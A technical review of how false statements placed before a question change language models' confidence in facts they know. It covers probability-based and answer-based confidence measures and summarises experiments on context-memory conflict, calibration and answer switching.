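# How contradictory statements change a language model's confidence in facts it knows

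## What it means for a language model to be confident in a fact

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It learns facts during training on a very large body of writing. Given the words "The capital of France is", for example, nearly any current model gives "Paris" a high probability. That probability often falls if the false sentence "The capital of France is London." comes first. Researchers want to know how far it falls, what inside the model causes the fall, and whether the result is better described as uncertainty or as a switch to another answer. The answers depend on which quantity they measure, because papers use "confidence" for at least six, and a false sentence can change one of them greatly while hardly changing another.

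### Scores, probabilities and an invented model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe such a model as a function that maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. To arrive at that distribution, the network first computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

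$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since the ratio $p_i / p_j$ equals $e^{z_i - z_j}$.

Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, a token can lose probability even when its own logit stays the same. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at probability 0.95, "London" at 0.01, and all other tokens together at 0.04. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The logit of "Paris" is about 4.55 higher than that of "London", because the natural logarithm of 95 is about 4.55. If something in the prompt raises the logit of "London" by 4.55 and leaves every other logit unchanged, both cities end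 up with a probability of about 0.49. A drop in the true answer's probability can therefore mean either that its own logit fell or that a rival's rose, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

To write text, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It can always take the most probable token, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the draws follow the model's own distribution, and near 0 they almost always yield the top token.

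### What the model has learned and what the prompt tells it

Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as what a model learns in training and encodes in its weights, the adjustable numbers of the network. Contextual knowledge is whatever the prompt supplies. She calls a disagreement between the two a context-memory conflict. She distinguishes this from intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact, so the model is unstable on that fact even before a prompt contradicts it. The capital of France is a good test case because it is what she calls a static fact, one with a single accepted version, so intra-memory conflict should rarely arise.

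The test has two conditions. In one, the prompt is "The capital of France is". In the other, it is "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is". In both, the experimenter measures the model's probabilities for the next word at the end of the prompt. "Paris" is the original answer, "London" is the stated answer, and the added sentence is the counterfactual statement. The model's weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the probability of "Paris" comes from the added text. It does not necessarily come from the text being false, because the added sentence also makes the prompt longer, repeats a phrase, and names a city.

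An experiment needs thousands of such facts. Meng and colleagues built a suitable dataset, CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) lists the contents of each record as a subject, a relation, the correct answer, a counterfactual answer and a paraphrase of the prompt. It traces the material to an older collection of reworded factual prompts and the public database Wikidata. Meng and colleagues wanted to rewrite single facts in a model's weights, for example to make it treat Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and then check whether the false answer had become more probable than the true one. They chose false answers with low starting scores so that a successful edit would require a substantial change. The prompt test can use the same pairs of answers, but it places the false sentence before the question instead of changing the weights.

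A model may not know every fact in CounterFact. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the cases that Meng and colleagues tested, and on average the true answer was only 4.8 percentage points more probable. For the larger GPT-J, the figures were 16.3% and 7.2 points. To measure a loss of confidence in known facts, researchers must first ask each question without added text and keep only those that the model answers correctly with high probability. The remaining facts will differ between models, which matters when comparing a small model with a large one.

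### Reading confidence from the probabilities

The most direct measure of confidence is the token probability of the original answer, which is 0.95 in the invented case. The confidence drop is the fall in this probability when the counterfactual statement is added. This measure can understate confidence because it applies to a specific word rather than to the answer itself. A model may continue "The capital of France is" with "a" or "the", on its way to "the city of Paris", and the probability it assigns to those words doesn't indicate doubt about the capital. Names that take several tokens are also harder to compare, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and longer sequences score lower for that reason alone. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this because the answer is a single letter. But if the options include London, the false answer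 appears in the prompt even without the counterfactual statement, so the baseline is no longer clean.

The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers. If the top answer has a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up, London, has 0.01, the margin is 0.94. The margin shows how close the model is to giving a different answer, but it ignores the rest of the distribution. A model that gives its top two answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 has the same margin as one that gives them 0.05 and 0.04, even though the second model puts most of its probability on other answers.

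The same change in probability can be a small or large change in confidence. A fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is slight, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.949 takes the odds on the answer from 999 to 1 down to less than 19 to 1. In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, the first fall is 0.20 and the second is about 3.98. The baseline of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Log-odds are often the fairer scale for well-known facts, whose probabilities are close to 1, but they can also exaggerate small differences. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3, though almost no user would notice the difference in the answers.

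Entropy describes the whole distribution instead of one answer:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. For the invented baseline, the three terms are 0.049 for Paris, 0.046 for London and 0.129 for everything else, which gives about 0.22 nats. Three equally likely outcomes would give 1.10. The value depends on how one groups the outcomes. If the remaining 0.04 were split evenly among forty tokens, each counted separately, the entropy would be about 0.37 nats. Low entropy shows that the model strongly favours some outcome, but not which one. A model that gave London 0.95 and Paris 0.01 would have the same entropy as the baseline.

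### Reading confidence from the answers

Entropy over tokens also treats two wordings of one answer as two answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If it answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94, although Paris now has a total probability of 0.9. The paper proposes semantic entropy, which is calculated by drawing several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy over the groups. In the second case, semantic entropy is 0.33. A smaller language model does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. When the researchers checked 300 of its groupings by hand,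 it was right on 92.7% of them for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

One variant of semantic entropy doesn't need the model's probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) count how many of the sampled answers fall into each group. This discrete version picked out wrong answers about as well as the full one. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a simpler number, the share of samples in the most common group.

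Agreement between samples measures confidence in known facts only coarsely. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers per question. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.95, all ten answers will be "Paris" about 60% of the time. At 0.90, this still happens about 35% of the time, so ten samples can easily miss a drop from 0.95 to 0.90. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. In one case that Farquhar and colleagues report, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and registered uncertainty where there was none. They also stress that semantic entropy does not catch errors that a model makes consistently, so a model that answers "London" all ten times scores as perfectly certain.

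The easiest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. The prompt instructs the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". This is called stated confidence. The model generates it as text, like the rest of its output, so it need not match the probabilities the model assigns to the answer.

When models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, they mostly choose numbers near the top. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those; GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. For every model tested, a scale from 0 to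 20 separated right from wrong answers better than the usual scale, which suggests that some of the clustering comes from a tendency to write round numbers. The clustering is worse in small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models stated 95% or more on over 87% of trials, though the study also found information inside the models that tracked confidence from question to question (a correlation of 0.50). So if a model states 95 both before and after the sentence about London, its token probability for the fact may have fallen a lot or not at all.

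A method called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and measures the probability of "true" or "yes". *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) argues that a claim's appearance in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, especially on topics the model knows little about. A model might then give 60% to each of two different birth years for the same person. In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the answer the model was most likely to write matched the answer it was most likely to endorse on only 592. This is a problem for the France test, because asking how sure a model is of "London" means putting "London" in the prompt, which is a milder form of the manipulation under study.

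### Base, tuned and closed models

A base model has only been trained to predict text. Developers usually turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow instructions and converse, in part by rewarding replies that people prefer. The two kinds of model differ in calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated even when confidence is measured over the meanings of their sampled answers. Their partly proven explanation is that a systematically overconfident model could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence, so training tends to remove the error. In their experiments, instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering.

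In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in base and tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns, widened it by another 2.7 points. With the template, confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on the method of asking, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply instead of the user's. A token probability of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge in a tuned model than in a base model, and where a false statement appears in the conversation can affect the confidence an experiment measures.

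Most people use tuned models, and the companies that sell the strongest ones often withhold the probabilities. A researcher can read every logit of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but sees only what the company's interface returns for a closed one. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns log-probabilities only when its reasoning is switched off, and the earlier GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error when asked for them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide to using Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the field for log-probabilities as ignored. The only evidence for Google's models is a user's complaint on the company's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, which reports that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

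Repeated sampling is still possible, but Anthropic's interface for OpenAI's software returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. A newer Chinese-language edition of the guide, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. This doesn't affect agreement measures, which need a temperature of 1 anyway, but it rules out the near-deterministic runs that many experiments use to get one stable answer per question. For these models, a researcher can count how often "Paris" changes to "London" and record the confidence numbers in the model's answers, but would need very many samples to detect a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95.

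## How far a false statement lowers the probability of the true answer

Most experiments count answers rather than measure probabilities. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a false sentence in front of it, then report how often the model still answers correctly or how often it repeats the false claim. These counts are only indirect evidence about confidence. If the false sentence lowers the probability of the correct answer "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers "Paris" and its accuracy stays the same. For a fact the model is less sure of, a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 can be enough to make another answer more likely than the correct one.

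If a false statement changes a model's answer, we can calculate the minimum amount by which the correct answer's probability fell. A program that always picks the most probable token writes "London" instead of "Paris" only when "London" is at least as probable, so "Paris" has a probability of at most 0.5. If "Paris" started at 0.95, its probability fell by at least 0.45. Counting changed answers can therefore show that large drops happen even for facts the model was confident about, but it misses every drop that leaves the original answer most probable.

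### Accuracy with a false sentence in front of the question

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured accuracy with and without added sentences. They took 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in, from the existing LRE dataset. They used half of the 594 facts for questions and the other half as material for the added sentences. A typical question was "Which country is Tokyo in?", and the counterfactual statement was "Tokyo is part of France." In one control, the added sentence was true but about something else ("Paris is part of France."). In the other, it was the model's own answer to the question alone.

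The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each wrote its answer freely, and the researchers checked whether the text contained the right name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question alone | False sentence, same subject | True sentence, other subject | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 29.3 | 7.6 | 57.6 |
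| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 69.0 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 55.3 | 73.0 | 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Average | 74.1 | 46.5 | 55.9 | 69.8 |

The false sentence lowered accuracy in all six models. Accuracy fell the most in the base version of Llama, from 79.4% to 22.4%. The tuned version started at almost the same level and fell less than half as much. These averages include questions that the models couldn't answer even without the false sentence, so they don't measure the effect on known facts alone.

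*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests models only on questions they answer correctly with no added text, between 265 and 296 per condition. When the prompt contained a wrong fact, a Qwen model was still right on 8.2% of these questions and a Llama model on 12.0%. Qwen mostly gave a wrong answer, and Llama mostly declined to answer. Another type of faulty text, which the paper calls "broken", left about two thirds of the answers correct in both models. The test sets no minimum probability for the original correct answers, so the models may have given some of them a low probability even before the faulty text was added.

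### How much of the loss comes from the contradiction

In Liu and Chu's experiment, the unrelated true sentence "Paris is part of France" lowered the probability of the true answer about Tokyo by an average of 18.2 percentage points across the six models, compared with 27.6 for the false sentence. On those averages, about two thirds of the loss would have happened without any contradiction. However, the base version of Gemma skews the comparison, because its probability fell 49.4 points after the true sentence and only 27.8 after the false one. Without that model, the average losses are 12.0 and 27.6 points. In the three tuned models they are 4.1 and 17.3, so contradiction seems to account for most of the loss there.

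These differences are rough. In another of the paper's tests with true sentences, the base version of Llama lost 19.6 points instead of 34.7. Base models also don't reliably answer questions. If one continues the prompt with another statement about a city, that counts as a wrong answer, even if the model would still favour "Japan" when made to choose.

An unrelated true sentence can lower the probability of the true answer because it names a rival answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced the term contextual entrainment for a model's tendency to raise the probability of words that have appeared in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. Under the softmax formula, a higher logit for the rival answer "France" lowers the probability of the true answer "Japan". Both that paper and Liu and Chu trace the effect to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry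 information from one position in the text to another.

A false statement can distract a model more than a true one even when neither contradicts the right answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* asked a model where Greece is located and added either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa" to the prompt. The false sentence raised the logit of the continent it named much more than the true one did, and it distracted the model more from "Europe". Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because each sentence names one wrong continent once. Liu and Chu note that this work covered only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

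Neither control repeats the subject of the question. "The capital of Poland is not London" does, without contradicting the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) put sentences like this, or their false counterparts without "not", before the question and compared the probabilities of the two capitals. They tested Pythia, a family of open research models of different sizes. With the false sentence, Pythia-12B preferred the wrong capital on 51% of 2,000 prompts, and adding "not" reduced that to 9%. For Pythia-160M, the smallest model tested, the figures were 96% and 97%. The small model copied the city regardless of what the sentence meant, while most of the effect in the large model depended on the meaning.

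Repeating a model's own answer before the question had little effect on most of the models Liu and Chu tested. Average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, mainly because the tuned version of Gemma lost 27.6. Four of the other five models gained between 0.6 and 2.1 points, which is within the range of chance for 297 questions. This control shows that extra text easily disrupts some models, but not that models generally lose accuracy when they see their own answer first. For the models that are easily disrupted, a loss of accuracy after a false sentence is weaker evidence that the contradiction caused it.

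### When the true sentence gains probability

Liu and Chu also measured log-probabilities, though for whole sentences and not just for the answer. For a reply $r$ of $|r|$ tokens, a question $q$ and an added sentence $c$, they calculate

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{|r|}\left[\ln p(r_i \mid c, q, r_{<i}) - \ln p(r_i \mid q, r_{<i})\right]$$

Here $r_{<i}$ is the tokens of the reply before token $i$. A positive value means the added sentence made the reply more probable, on average per token. Liu and Chu call this quantity entrainment when the reply is the added sentence itself, and distraction otherwise. Across the six models, including a sentence in the prompt raised that sentence's mean log-probability by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable.

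The false sentence also made the true sentence more probable. After "Tokyo is part of France", the model was more likely to write "Tokyo is part of Japan", even though it answered the question correctly less often. The reply it had originally given in its own words became less probable. The researchers call the increase for the true sentence counterintuitive and compare it to earlier findings that worked examples with wrong labels can still improve a model's performance.

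A likely reason is that the measure averages over the whole sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that "Tokyo", "is", "part" and "of" each gain 1.0 in log-probability because the prompt has just used the same phrase, while "Japan" loses 2.0. The average rises by 0.4, even though the probability of "Japan" falls to less than a seventh of its earlier value. The useful measure of confidence in a fact is the true answer's probability at the point where it diverges from the false answer. Liu and Chu's accuracy figures are stronger evidence of a loss than their sentence probabilities, but accuracy doesn't measure how much probability the true answer lost.

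### Wrong documents and earlier commercial models

Before these experiments, the best-known figures came from Wu, Wu and Zou (2024). *ClashEval*, their paper, imitated retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and puts them in the prompt. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that answered it, and then changed the answer in the document. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants. "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

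Wu and colleagues measured how often six models gave a document's wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly without the document. GPT-3.5 did so 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o 60.8%, Llama-3 52.9%, Gemini 1.5 49.0%, Claude Sonnet 40.1% and Claude Opus 31.3%. Wu and colleagues summarise this as models overriding their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, which is true only of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All six models have since been replaced, and the test set contains far more errors than ordinary search results would.

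The models sometimes replaced a correct answer with something other than the document's false claim. Llama-3 kept its correct answer in 20.8% of cases and gave some other reply in 26.3%. Claude Opus kept its correct answer in 58.5% and gave some other reply in 10.2%. Measuring only how often a model adopts the false claim would therefore understate how often it loses the correct answer.

The models adopted larger errors less often. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the document's claim 30% less often than GPT-4o. For the three models that provided token probabilities, the researchers also recorded the probability of the model's answer before it saw the document. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of adoption. On those fitted lines, a model is only 4 to 18 points less likely to abandon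 an answer that starts at 0.95 than one that starts at 0.55.

### Scores for persuasive contexts and susceptible facts

ClashEval gives the probability of the answer before the document appears, but measures the effect of the document by whether the answer changes. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the change in the probabilities themselves. Their persuasion score compares the distribution over all answers $a$ with and without a context $c$:

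$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the context changes nothing. Averaging it over many contexts gives the susceptibility score of a question about a particular person, place or thing:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q)$$

Both scores differ from the confidence drop. In the invented baseline from before, "Paris" has a probability of 0.95, "London" has 0.01 and all other answers together have 0.04. Suppose a false sentence lowers "Paris" by 0.46, to 0.49. If "London" rises to 0.49 and the other answers fall to 0.02, the persuasion score is about 1.57 nats. If "London" stays at 0.01 and the lost probability is spread over the other answers, the score is about 0.94. A true sentence that makes "Paris" even more probable also gets a score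 above zero, because any change in the probabilities does.

Du and colleagues also describe susceptibility as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer once the context is known. This is exactly true only if the baseline $p(a \mid q)$ is the average of the answer distributions over all the contexts. The model's distribution for the question alone can differ from that average, which is another reason not to read susceptibility as the amount by which a false sentence lowers the true answer's probability.

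To apply the scores, Du and colleagues used the public database YAGO to write 122 types of questions, and tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each type, they used 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 added sentences. They used the probabilities of the next token to approximate the probabilities of the answers. For every model, sentences that mentioned the question's subject were more persuasive than other sentences on at least 95% of the open question types.

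A higher persuasion score often went with a changed answer. For 59% of the open question types and 34% of the yes-or-no types, the sentences that made the 6.9-billion-parameter model repeat their claim had significantly higher scores than the ones that left its answer unchanged. A sentence can shift a lot of probability without changing the answer, and a small shift is sometimes enough to change it.

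The scores weakly support the idea that a model's answers about familiar subjects are harder to change. In the same model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open question types and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no types. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Rare pairs had both high and low scores, but high scores were much less frequent among common pairs.

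### Popular facts in newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the effect of familiarity in GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. It divided 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. Each subject in the least popular group had at most 373 views, and each in the most popular had at least 2,893. One false sentence was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

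He showed each model the false sentence in two ways. In one, the sentence came before the question. In the other, the model first answered the question, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new, conflicting source and asked again. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After own answer, least popular | After own answer, most popular |
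|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the sentence stood alone, popularity made a clear difference only in Llama. When the models had already given their own answers, popularity mattered in four of the five. In a regression on this second version, the odds of adopting the false answer fell by 31% to 40% for every 2.7-fold rise in page views. Gemini's result is doubtful because it is not significant when the analysis includes replies that gave neither answer. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of the cases, so its low adoption rates don't mean that it kept its original answer whenever it didn't adopt the false one.

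The effect of popularity is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without added text, and a switch from one wrong answer to another isn't a loss of knowledge. If a model is more often wrong about obscure films, it should also change its answers about them more easily. Second, in the version with a first answer, the prompt includes that answer, so any tendency to copy words from the prompt raises the probability of both the original answer and the false one.

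In another version of the test, a single message gave the model its earlier answer, followed by the false sentence and the question. Knowing the answer made almost no difference for GPT-5.5, which adopted the false answer for 98.2% of the 279 facts it had answered correctly and 98.3% of the 171 it had got wrong. Claude's rates were 93.2% and 95.4%. Llama was the only model with a significant difference, at 56.6% for facts it had right and 83.0% for those it had wrong. Jeripity Venkata didn't measure token probabilities, so we can't tell from these results whether popular facts lost less probability when the model kept the true answer.

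The effect of familiarity also disappears in some open models. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated and extended a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, which used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They created 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries, and tested 31 models on them. In their main results, P(mem) is the share of prompts on which a model gives the original answer, not the token probability of that answer.

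In 17 of the 31 models, the original answer, the true capital, survived noticeably more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Pythia-12B kept 10.9% of its original answers for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% for the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the shares were 11.4% and 9.3%. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may learn even rare countries well enough that frequency no longer matters. Their frequency estimates may also not match Qwen's training data well. Qwen3-14B may show little effect of frequency simply because it gave the original answer less than 3% of the time for every group of countries, which left little room for differences. That can't explain the result for its base version, which gave the original answer about a quarter of the time for both the rarest and the most common countries.

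How often models kept the original answer also depended on the type of fact. Averaged over all 31 models, they kept it on 58% of prompts about official languages, 30% about capitals, 18% about book authors and 7% about company founders. The low figures for authors and founders partly reflect missing knowledge. Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors correctly even without a false sentence. Languages and capitals are a fairer comparison, since models above about 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of each right without a false sentence.

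### The same fact in a different prompt

The wording of the question can matter more than how familiar the fact is. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and tried five ways of asking for the capital. Qwen3-14B favoured the original answer on 0.0% of prompts in the question-and-answer format, 71.0% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", and 95.0% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Results for most of the newer models varied almost as much, while those for the GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 percentage points.

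Repeating the false sentence made the false answer more likely. With two copies before the question instead of one, every Pythia model favoured the false capital on 85% to 97% of prompts, and further copies added little. A coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false claim also raised the rate of false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-Base-8B, the rate rose from 39% to 97%.

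Unrelated text between the false sentence and the question had no consistent effect, so length alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers inserted 128 tokens about plant cells, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3.

The effect of instruction-tuning varies between models. It reduced the damage from false statements in all three of Liu and Chu's pairs of models. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 kept their original answers an average of 20.9 points more often than the base versions, but tuned Qwen3 models kept them 12.7 points less often. The researchers gave every model plain text without a chat template, which isn't how people normally use tuned models, so these differences may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

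Jeripity Venkata found the largest change when he told the models which source to use. He put the same false sentences in front of 100 questions and told the models to answer either only from the document or from their own knowledge. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it on 6.1% of the questions, Claude on 7.6% and Gemini on 11.8%, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 had repeated nearly all of the false sentences when it was given neither instruction. Because it rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge, those earlier answers are poor evidence that the false sentences had made the original facts unavailable to it.

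## The difference between losing confidence and changing the answer

When "Paris" loses probability, other answers gain the same amount in total. Those answers determine whether the model has become uncertain about the capital of France or has switched to a different capital. Most of the lost probability can go to "London", the answer in the false sentence. "Paris" and "London" can also end up equally probable, or the lost probability can go to answers that the prompt never mentioned. The table gives an invented example of each outcome, starting from the same baseline as before.

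| | Paris | London | Everything else | Confidence drop | Entropy (nats) | Persuasion score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | | 0.22 | |
| Moves to London | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 2.94 |
| Splits between the two | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| Spreads to other answers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.52 |

"Paris" loses the most probability when it moves to "London", yet entropy rises the least. If more probability moved, leaving "Paris" at 0.01 and "London" at 0.95, entropy would return to 0.22 after peaking at about 0.83, when the two cities were equally probable. A rise in entropy can therefore mean that the model has only partly switched answers. A stronger false statement could then lower entropy while making "Paris" even less probable.

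The persuasion score can't be used to identify the outcome either. It is almost the same for the split and the spread because it measures how far the distribution moved, not where the probability went. Augenstein describes a related measure, the coherent persuasion score, which approximates the shift in the meaning of a model's answers when the context competes with its knowledge. It is also a single number, so it has the same limitation.

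The "everything else" column can also mislead because it gives only a total. If all of its 0.50 belongs to "Lyon", the model now answers "Lyon", which is another change of answer. If ten cities share the 0.50 equally, "Paris" is still the most probable answer at 0.30, and entropy, counted over the separate cities, is about 2.18 instead of 1.03. This spread over many answers is what people usually mean by uncertainty.

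Raising the logit of "London" alone by 4.55 produces the tie described earlier, and raising it by 6 gives "London" a probability of about 0.80 and "Paris" 0.19. When only this logit rises, the split is therefore a stage on the way to the move. Raising it alone cannot produce the spread, because that makes every other answer less probable. For the spread, the logit of "Paris" must fall relative to those of the other answers, not just that of "London". If it falls by 3.7 and the other logits stay the same, "Paris" has a probability of 0.32, "London" 0.14 and all other answers together 0.54.

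Averages over many questions hide these differences. Suppose the false sentence has no effect on half of the questions and reverses the model's answer on the other half, so that the original answer has a probability of 0.95 in one half and 0.01 in the other. The averages are then 0.48 for the original answer, 0.48 for the stated answer and 0.04 for everything else, as in the split, although the model strongly favors one answer on every question. The average entropy per question would distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.22 here and 0.83 in the split. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a result that either pattern could produce. When the premises of a reasoning problem contradicted what models had learned, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the baseline for the task, and the answers alternated between stored facts and facts from the prompt.

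### Correct and wrong documents about health

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured both answers and confidence on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question comes with two web documents, one that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, giving them either document alone, both in either order, or neither. They calculated confidence by applying the softmax to the logits for "YES" and "NO" alone. The table shows averages over the six models. The last column is the calibration error, a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

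| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 15.1 |
| Correct | 91.6 | 5.7 |
| Wrong | 42.5 | 45.6 |
| Correct, then wrong | 82.5 | 8.4 |
| Wrong, then correct | 71.4 | 16.8 |

Accuracy was 49 points lower with the wrong document alone than with the correct one alone, but confidence was only about 5 points lower. The confidence gap can be calculated from two reported changes that end in the same prompt, with the correct document first and the wrong one second. Adding the wrong document after the correct one lowered confidence by an average of 4.8 points, while adding the correct document before the wrong one raised it by 0.6 points. The models were thus nearly as confident when most of their answers were wrong. With only the wrong document, they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one just 47.7% of the time, slightly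 worse than chance.

The prompts partly explain the low accuracy. Every prompt that included a document also included an instruction to answer from "the given contextual knowledge". A model that repeated a document's wrong answer was therefore following instructions, and Jeripity Venkata found that such instructions can change nearly every answer. Han and colleagues also kept the questions that the models got wrong without a document, so the results aren't limited to facts the models knew.

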